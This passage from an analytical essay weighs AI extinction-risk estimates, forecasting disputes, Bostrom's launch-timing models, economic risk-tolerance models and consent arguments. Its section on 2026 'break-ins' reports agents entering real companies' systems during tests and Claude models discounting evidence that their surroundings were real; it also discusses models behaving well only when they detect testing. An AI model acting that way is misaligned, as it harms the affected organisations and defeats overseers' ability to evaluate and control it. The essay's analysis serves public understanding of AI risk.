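Shlegeris's probability is twice Hubinger's, over a tenth of the time, but the outcome he describes includes wars and the release of bioweapons, which most people might survive. Williams's estimate assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so it could be consistent with a much lower overall figure. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

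News coverage changed the timeframe of Hubinger's estimate. He wrote "within the next decade", which means by 2036, but a summary in Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortened this to "this decade", and the headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed the date to 2030. The confusion probably came from Coxon, who had written "by the end of the decade" but gave no percentage. Hubinger was also speaking for himself and later added that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

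"Catastrophe" is just as vague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks, and the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad software failure could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

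The people in the table know the technology well, but they have read the same arguments and several have worked together, so their seven estimates are weaker evidence of how likely catastrophe is than seven independent measurements would be. The estimates are still good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously.

### Why forecasters give lower numbers

Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars, are much less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

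The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, and most of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives the final figures as 20% and 0.12%. Two months of reading and argument narrowed the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold. Much of the disagreement came from general views about how the world works. Lack of information can't be the main reason, since both groups had seen each other's best evidence.

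A good forecasting record is an uncertain guide to whom to trust about AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated its progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was also too cautious, predicting a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, when models reached 94% by September.

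This is a good reason to distrust superforecasters on how soon superintelligence might arrive, but a weaker reason to distrust them on whether everyone will die. If the doubtful person in the example raises the first probability from 0.3 to 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged, the overall probability rises from 0.3% to 0.8%. Most of the disagreement is about AI's goals and people's ability to stop it, and Todd's scores don't test either.

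AI programs now forecast ordinary events at least as well as the best humans, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to unusual questions. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that AI forecasters in one project put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, so the chance of extinction would have to be lower still.

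### The skeptics

Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but he sees little sign of the predicted upheaval in growth, jobs or daily life. The phrase "normal technology" comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in a 2025 essay that AI resembles electricity. Inventions may come quickly, but companies, hospitals and governments take decades to reorganize around them, and in the meantime people learn to control them with audits, monitoring and law. On this view, a machine's power depends on what people let it run, and they can be selective about that.

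If this is right, it lowers the third probability in the example most, because slow adoption gives people time to notice trouble. The argument is less reassuring if AI can take control of systems that nobody handed over, or if people stop being selective about what they hand over. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war.

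In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) also criticize the probability estimates themselves. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but they argue that nothing resembles extinction by AI. A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. This works for asteroids because their impacts follow known physics, but no such theory covers AI risk, which depends on inventions and politics. They conclude that people are reporting hunches. They reposted the essay in autumn 2026 with a new preface, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they considered the latest estimates no more rigorous.

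Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't make someone's hunches about catastrophe reliable. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and a second is identical except that she never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million predictions to be 95% sure of telling which was better, and under another, about a trillion. People could therefore exaggerate tiny risks all their lives without anyone finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it.

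The thought experiment shows that exaggeration could go unnoticed, not that it happens. It also works best for very small probabilities. Someone who gave 10% to thousands of things that almost never happen would soon be seen to be wrong, although forecasts of AI takeover can't be tested over thousands of cases. The argument counts against low estimates such as 0.38% as well as higher ones such as 10%, and a government that ignores the danger is still assuming that it is small.

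Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking for more than one number. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you have firm evidence for a star on one side in six. But as many as four sides in six could have one, since only two are known to be blank. Lohn calls one in six the "belief" and four in six the "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

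A P(doom) of 25% can hide this gap. It might come from someone with strong evidence who is 75% certain that all will be well, or from someone with almost no evidence who leans three to one towards safety on the little there is. For the second person, the belief in catastrophe is about 0.1% and its plausibility is 99.7%. In much of the public quarrel, one side points out how little evidence there is for catastrophe and the other points out how little there is against it. Lohn's method shows this lack of evidence but not how to act on it.

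Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that claims about AI extinction can't be falsified. If everyone is alive in 2036, that won't prove Hubinger wrong, because his estimate allowed for an almost 90% chance of survival. People who say the danger is negligible also can't be proved wrong before a catastrophe happens. Parts of the argument are testable, such as whether models disobey instructions or their abilities keep growing, and people on both sides could say in advance which results would change their minds.

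The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), considers the numbers a distraction. He thinks the AI industry has imposed the story of a godlike machine that only its makers understand, and that journalists accept it because they assume those makers know best. He has a point about expertise, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an expert on how armies or governments would respond to a dangerous one. But the story could still be true even if it serves the industry's interests, and Hinton and Bengio tell much the same one from outside the industry.

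Bareis and colleagues looked for hidden assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found loose definitions of AGI and authors who assumed that machines would become conscious. Some papers offered suspiciously exact figures, such as a claim that one type of AI system could reduce the risk to about 0.05%. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that any powerful AI would need.

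The review is a fair warning about that literature, but it leaves out the blogs, books and commentaries that Bareis and colleagues say dominate the debate. It therefore misses many of the arguments that persuade people. They also gathered the papers they reviewed in September 2024, before companies widely used AI agents. Häggström's three claims require only a capable machine with the wrong goals, not a conscious one.

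### What the 2026 break-ins add

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which involved 700 of OpenAI's agents, according to the Los Angeles Times, gave both sides something new to argue about. Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents that year, in which their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. Its staff had told the Claude models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

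These incidents do support part of claim 2. The models pursued a goal by means their developers didn't want and ignored signs that they were doing harm, so such behavior is no longer limited to scenarios invented in a laboratory. The incidents also show that some of the best-funded AI companies can fail to keep an agent inside a test, which should make people less confident about the third step in the example.

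The break-ins are poor evidence for the rest of the argument. The models were trying to finish tasks that people had set, and nothing suggests that they sought power for its own sake or had plans that outlasted the test. They also came nowhere near defeating humanity. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology would also have expected careless companies to have accidents, so the break-ins don't favor Yudkowsky's view much over Narayanan's. A model that hid its intrusion, resisted shutdown and copied itself elsewhere would be far stronger evidence.

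### Who has to prove what

With evidence this poor, whoever has to prove their case will probably lose. Häggström, who puts the current risk in double digits, thinks developers should have to show that the danger is small before they release a model, but he doubts that they can. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a clever model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Developers can trust the results only if they already know that the model won't deceive them, which is one of the things the tests are meant to establish.

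Häggström compares the release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it almost certainly wouldn't, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, and that more research was needed. Both judgments turned out well, but Häggström objects that the people in charge went ahead without being sure.

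Narayanan and Kapoor instead place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For instance, a government that wants to stop companies from releasing their models openly should be able to explain to the people who would lose out why the danger is real.

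The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the burden of proof depends on whether someone is seeking permission or making an accusation. A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show that it is safe, while a journalist who accuses the company of poisoning its customers has to show that it did. Developers who want permission to expose everyone to a new technology are like the drug company, and critics who accuse particular people of helping to destroy humanity are like the journalist. If developers fail to prove safety, that could justify withholding permission, but it would not prove the accusation.

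Still, a charge of recklessness requires less proof. Someone who fires into a dark room can be reckless even if it was empty, as long as there was good reason to think people might be inside. Critics of AI need to show only that there is a serious reason to fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that developers are going ahead without ruling it out. The surveys, experiments and break-ins are each weak evidence, but together they are enough to meet that standard.

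The estimates don't justify the sentence "People who campaign for faster AI development are helping humanity destroy itself", which treats the destruction as already under way. A critic could defensibly say that these campaigners favor something that might destroy humanity, and that informed people put the probability anywhere from well under 1% to more than half. A supporter could defend the low end of that range, but not the claim that the danger is a hoax. Even a doubtful person's estimate of 0.3% would mean 24 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone, and whether that is too many depends on what the world would get in return.

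## Weighing the risk against the benefits and the cost of waiting

Even a large risk can be worth taking when the alternative is worse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most thorough case that this is true of superintelligence. Bostrom, who became known for warning about human extinction, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to play roulette are unharmed, whereas people who forgo superintelligence still grow old. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to say that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

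He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but success would bring many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on things like the patient's tolerance for risk and the chance that a better surgeon will become available.

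In the paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. He deliberately leaves out future generations, and much of the disagreement about his results is over that choice.

### The 97% rule

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%, and at that rate people would live for about another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

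(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x up to about 97%. The general version is that launching is worthwhile if:

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If quality stays the same, the limit is 97% again. If life becomes twice as good, the limit rises only to 98.6%, because it was already close to 100%.

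Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative figure, since it ignores cures for things other than aging and more exotic possibilities such as uploading minds to computers. It is conservative only if superintelligence would abolish aging in the first place. Suppose it merely added 20 years to everyone's life. The limit for an average person would then fall to 33%, and it would vary a lot with age:

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk for 20 extra years | Highest acceptable risk for a 1,400-year life |
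|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 99% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% |

Suppose launching a superintelligence carried a 50% risk of killing everyone and would otherwise give each person 20 extra years of life. Someone with 10 years left would then have an even chance of living 30 more, an average of 15, while someone with 60 years left would have an even chance of living 80 more, an average of 40. The launch would be a treatment for the first person but self-harm for the second. A hospital patient can choose surgery without exposing other patients to its risks, but a superintelligence would affect both people.

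Bostrom accepts that interests conflict in this way. He thinks that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, the case for speed gets stronger.

An opposing view is that a life is complete at about 70, so that dying at 30 is a tragedy but living to 300 adds little. This would favor a longer wait, because the young would have much to lose and the old little to gain. Bostrom suspects that the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not of how much anyone would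 value living for centuries.

### When to launch

Hardly anyone proposes to launch a superintelligence either today or never. Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger. People go on dying in the meantime, but a later launch is less likely to kill everyone. If the risk starts at p0 and shrinks at a continuous rate r, the best wait in years is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

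If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula also implies a simple stopping rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), wherever it started. With Bostrom's death rates, it gives these results:

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
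|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best waiting time is short when research goes quickly, because the work is soon done, and also when it goes very slowly, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The result in the top row is hard to accept. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under the model would be to launch immediately, even at a 50% chance of killing everyone.

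Several adjustments make the model more cautious. People often care less about a year in the distant future than about next year, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, an expectation of 40 more years is worth about 18 of today's years and an expectation of 1,400 is worth only about 33. The limit for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 44%, which is a huge change for such an ordinary assumption. In the timing model, the nine-year wait in the table becomes eleven. (If life after the launch would be far better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the good years to start soon.)

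Bostrom also allows for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, though under the simple model accepting is no better or worse than declining. When he adjusts mildly for this, the best waiting times get longer but stay fairly short in most of his cases.

His later models no longer assume that safety improves at a steady pace. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, and before anyone deploys it widely, they can study the system itself and use it in their research. Bostrom expects this to bring very fast progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up the arrival of AGI and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums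 up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test the system during the pause, they should base the launch date on the results instead of setting it in advance, launching early if the tests keep going well and holding back if they don't.

The burst of progress is an assumption, since nobody has had an AGI to study. Following only half of the advice would also be dangerous. People who want faster development can quote "swift to harbor", but anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning must also be ready to support a pause when a company has a finished AGI and strong commercial reasons to sell it. He notes that today's leading company is only a few months ahead, which would leave little time for a pause.

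He also doesn't think that every pause would help. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. For instance, work might move to less careful countries or into military programs, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### What a year's delay costs

The investor Marc Andreessen took a less cautious view in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Fortune (2023) quotes his conclusion that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that failing to prevent deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He thus turns the critics'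 accusation against the people who want to slow AI down.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. If a successful superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. The delay would save more lives than were lost only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

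The two invented people from the last section would draw opposite conclusions from this. The doubtful one put the chance of catastrophe at 0.3%, so a year's delay would not be worth 62 million deaths even if it removed the risk completely. The worried one put it at 12%, so a year's delay would be worth that many deaths if it removed one-sixteenth of the risk.

Andreessen is therefore wrong to make his claim about "any" delay. A year's delay that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would lead to 62 million deaths but prevent 83 million on average. He would be right about a delay that did nothing for safety.

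The break-even depends on several assumptions, especially that successful AI would prevent every death. If it prevented half of them, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.37 percentage points. Suppose instead that AI would give everyone just 20 more years. Those who died during the delay would each miss out on 20 years, whereas the average person would lose 60 to extinction, the 40 they could already expect and the 20 AI would have added. Counted in years of life, the break-even is then 0.25 points. If AI would prevent every death and also protect people from a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction by nuclear war or engineered disease, a year's delay would have to reduce the AI risk by about 0.85 points.

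Bostrom's timing model does not match the same death toll. To get an average of 40 more years of life from a constant death rate, he has to assume that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be over 200 million. The real rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. The model therefore greatly overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting.

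With the real death rate of 0.75%, and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the stopping rule would be to launch once the risk falls to 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that means waiting about 20 years instead of nine. Twenty years is too long, because today's population would be aging and dying faster by then, so the right wait on Bostrom's own terms is somewhere between the two.

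Andreessen also assumes that the AI someone slows down is the AI that would have saved lives. Fortune's writer asked whether anybody was seriously trying to hold back AI in science and medicine. Few people are, though a general halt to more capable models would probably delay some medical discoveries.

### What people would accept

People care about more than life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to dismiss the question rudely rather than name a figure such as 1% or 95%. Bostrom could say that such people are confused about their own interests. Häggström regards that as a kind of paternalism he dislikes, because it would mean taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give them very long lives.

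His claim about the average person is only a guess, but readers of Bostrom's paper made a similar complaint, that it left out ordinary wishes such as wanting one's children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replies that an old woman may want a later launch for her grandson's sake, while the grandson may want an earlier one for hers, so he thinks wishes about family might roughly cancel out. That seems fair, but the other two wishes don't cancel out in the same way.

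One reader found a troubling consequence of the 97% rule. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. The rule would therefore permit a scheme that kills 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because the average is 42 years each, slightly more than the 40 years people now have left on average. If a lottery picked the survivors, each person's prospects would be the same as in the original gamble. Anyone who finds the scheme monstrous has reason to question whether the gamble is any better, and it may well be worse, because its failure would leave nobody alive.

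Economists also estimate how much danger people will accept from what they pay for safety or demand for risky work. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from such evidence and values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. He then imagines an AI that makes everyone 10% richer for each year it runs but also has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Another year of use brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 6% (1% of something worth six times annual consumption), so it is worth it. At a 2% yearly risk, the expected loss would be 12%, so people should switch the AI off immediately.

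As people get richer, extra money adds less to their well-being and staying alive matters more. If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which Jones represents by a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

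Jones says that the yearly risks are "completely made up". His second model doesn't need them. It asks for the highest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept for a given benefit, assuming that without AI the economy would grow at 2% a year and people would live for 100 years:

| How quickly money loses its appeal | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and a 200-year life |
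|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent, because someone who is already comfortable has little left to buy. Longer life can justify more risk because it is the same kind of good as the life at stake. Doubling people's lifespans justifies a risk of a little over a quarter, which is large but far below 97%. Supporters who cite both economic growth and cures for disease to defend a large risk should therefore drop the growth figures.

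Other economists find even lower limits on acceptable risk when they count only gains in wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future of normal growth with one in which AI speeds up growth but may kill everyone immediately. When γ is 1, the acceptable risk ranges from about 5.5% to 91%, depending on how fast the economy grows and how patient people are. When γ is 2, it is never much above 0.001%. That is thousands of times lower than Jones's figure, mainly because their formula puts people today close to the maximum possible well-being, so AI could add almost nothing. The result varies too much to guide government policy, but it shows how much the case for taking the risk depends on risk tolerance. Growiec and Prettner point out that the heads of AI companies, who are making the decision, are probably more tolerant of risk than most people.

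People can also pay to make AI safer, so none of these models forces a choice between racing and stopping. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. During the Covid pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. A supporter of AI who accepts a 5% risk for the sake of the benefits should still object strongly if nobody spends the money to reduce it to 4%.

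### People who do not exist yet

Everyone alive today will die without a major medical breakthrough, but humanity won't, because new generations replace the dead, as they have for some 300,000 years. The surgery analogy therefore works for each person but fails for the species, which would be risking a very dangerous operation without having a fatal condition. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might be born in the future, extinction would be a far greater loss than eight billion lives.

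Bostrom used to be the best-known defender of that view. Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least as much as 100 million lives. By that estimate, a year's delay that cost 62 million lives would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by slightly less than a millionth of a percentage point. On the person-affecting view, the delay had to reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points to break even, which is over a million times more. This disagreement about who counts makes far more difference to the result than any disagreement about the technology.

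Few people hold either view in its pure form. Most care somewhat about future generations, but not enough to sacrifice everyone now alive for them. Even a little of this concern changes Bostrom's results. One reader reworked his model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, purely selfish people would wait eight months and launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone. People willing to make the 10% sacrifice would wait about eleven years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%.

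Harsher readers compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone for a longer life. The comparison is unfair. As other readers pointed out, many generous people hold the view sincerely, because they think helping people who exist matters more than creating new people. A better objection is that under Bostrom's rule, an earlier generation offered the same bargain should have accepted a 97% chance that none of us would ever be born.

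Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He also argued that governments already act more in line with the person-affecting view than the impersonal one, since they spend much more on their current citizens than on people who will live centuries from now, and often leave those people their debts.

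Häggström calls the paper's warning about its limits a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation, and he wants Bostrom to take responsibility for which calculation he chose to do first. This is a criticism of Bostrom's priorities, so it can't show that the calculation is wrong. But the abstract does state flatly that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", and a hurried politician could easily miss the condition that future generations don't count. (Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent.)

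Concern for the future doesn't always favor caution. Jones found that when he gave later generations more weight and assumed that AI would double everyone's lifespan, the acceptable risk rose to about 91%, because they would live longer too. But his model compares using AI with never having it. If people could get the same long lives by waiting for a safer AI, future generations would be much better off if they waited.

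Governments may not need to settle these questions. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democracy could not base its policy on the impersonal view, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

Readers also object that Bostrom's main models treat superintelligence as the only way to avoid an ordinary death, when medical research or weaker AI might also lengthen lives. This objection applies no matter whose lives are counted. Bostrom does consider the possibility in his paper, writing that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safe launch, since most people alive now would still be alive then. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is. He told readers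 that such treatments would be a good reason to wait longer, and that progress on them has been slow so far.

### Why the same risk cannot be taken again and again

Some people want advanced AI for what they might learn from it. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name refers to the scholar who sold his soul to the devil. Aaronson said his own parameter might be as high as 2%. The answers he hoped for included the true quantum theory of gravity and an account of what came before the Big Bang.

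Aaronson explained in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that the 2% was a risk of catastrophe he would accept, and not a forecast, as many readers had thought. Confusingly, he then made a forecast that was also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favored going ahead "with extreme caution".

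A Faust parameter is a limit on the total risk someone would accept, but it is easy to misuse as a limit on each new model. Suppose every major release carried a 2% chance of killing everyone, and developers approved each one because 2% seemed tolerable. The chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 0.49. Humanity would be slightly more likely to die than to survive, although nobody had approved a risk above 2%. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. Several companies release major models every year, so 35 releases isn't many.

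This calculation treats the risks as independent, which they may not be. If all 35 models use the same alignment method, and everything depends on whether that method works, the total risk could be much closer to 2%. A developer who wants to rely on this argument has to explain why the risks are linked, and can't simply assess each release as if the earlier ones had carried no risk.

Aaronson also resisted a halt because of what happened with nuclear power. He argued that campaigners against it in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but by making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, they kept people burning coal and gas, which made climate change worse. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he agreed about nuclear power but didn't think the lesson applied to AI.

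Alexander's argument is about how much to bet. Suppose you have $1,000 and can guess coin flips correctly 75% of the time. You double your stake when you are right and lose it when you are wrong. Betting everything on each flip gives the highest average winnings, about $7,500 after five flips. But a single wrong guess wipes you out, so there is a 76% chance that you will be broke by then. Staking half each time is much better. In his view, most technologies are good bets on which society stakes only part of what it has, so it can survive a few disasters like Chernobyl. With a technology that could kill everyone, society stakes everything. If people tried ten such technologies, each with an even chance of going well, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of living in unimaginable abundance, and otherwise they would all be dead.

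Alexander doesn't rule out taking such a bet. He finds a world that never builds AI, and eventually dies of something else, "pretty depressing". But he argues that a good record with other inventions is no reason to take this bet lightly.

This makes the claim "People who campaign for faster AI development are helping humanity destroy itself" harder to defend, because even a serious risk of extinction isn't enough to make it true. The critic also has to show that going faster would do more harm than good. This is fairly easy for someone who gives much weight to future generations, so long as extra time would make AI at least a little safer. If only people alive today count, getting AI a year sooner has to add roughly 0.75 percentage points to the risk before it does more harm than good, though the threshold is lower if AI would save fewer people than its supporters hope. A campaigner who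 thinks the whole risk is smaller than that can reasonably believe that faster development would save lives. One who accepts a risk of 10% or more, as many people in the industry do, needs to explain why another year of safety work would barely reduce it.

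## Whether anyone may take this risk on behalf of everyone

Even if faster development would save more lives than it puts at risk, it would still be unclear whether anyone may impose that risk on everyone. A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused surgery wrongs that patient, even if the operation succeeds. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery overlooks this problem, because a heart patient can decline the operation, while people who object to AI development would still be exposed to its risks.

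The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against adults only to prevent harm to others. How people treat themselves is their own business, and so is what they do with others who have given their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". One of Mill's examples is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander may drag him back if he doesn't know about the danger and there is no time to warn him. Otherwise, people may warn him but not stop him, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

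Mill's answer would change if the man were driving a bus, because he wrote that a definite risk of damage to other people moves a matter from liberty to morality or law. Building superintelligence is more like driving the bus, and "self-harm" describes only the danger to the builders themselves. If a hundred thousand people were working on the most advanced AI, there would be about 83,000 other people in danger for every one of them, and hardly any of those people chose the risk.

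### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström also uses a bridge example, in which you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to say no.

He was writing in August 2025 about Sam Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5. He points out that Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't know the odds, would be putting eight billion people at risk rather than four, and doesn't ask them first. He thinks all three differences give Altman more reason to hold back. GPT-5 came out that month and caused no catastrophe, but that doesn't settle whether releasing it was right, because a driver who jumped the bridge without asking would have done wrong even if the car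 landed safely.

The number of lives is the least convincing of the three differences, because a larger world also contains more people who could benefit. What each person stands to gain also matters, and a cure for dementia is a much larger gain than five minutes. A supporter could change the story so that one of the relatives is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. Many families would then tell the driver to jump, but he should still ask them, and their consent wouldn't entitle him to endanger a cyclist on the far side.

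Häggström doesn't think every risk needs permission. If the chance of a crash were one in 10³⁰, he would let the driver go ahead, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He declines to say exactly how large a risk must be before it needs permission. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a lot for one product, though he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

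A doctor needs a patient's informed consent, which means the patient understands the treatment and is free to refuse it. Häggström, following the Swedish philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson, says this rule is hard to extend to whole populations. If everyone affected had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, because somebody will always object to a dam or an airport. Without a veto, some people can't opt out of risks they have refused, so Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this arrangement informed consent.

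Häggström therefore asks for collective consent instead. In 2025 he wanted elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks that a "solid majority of the world's population" agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

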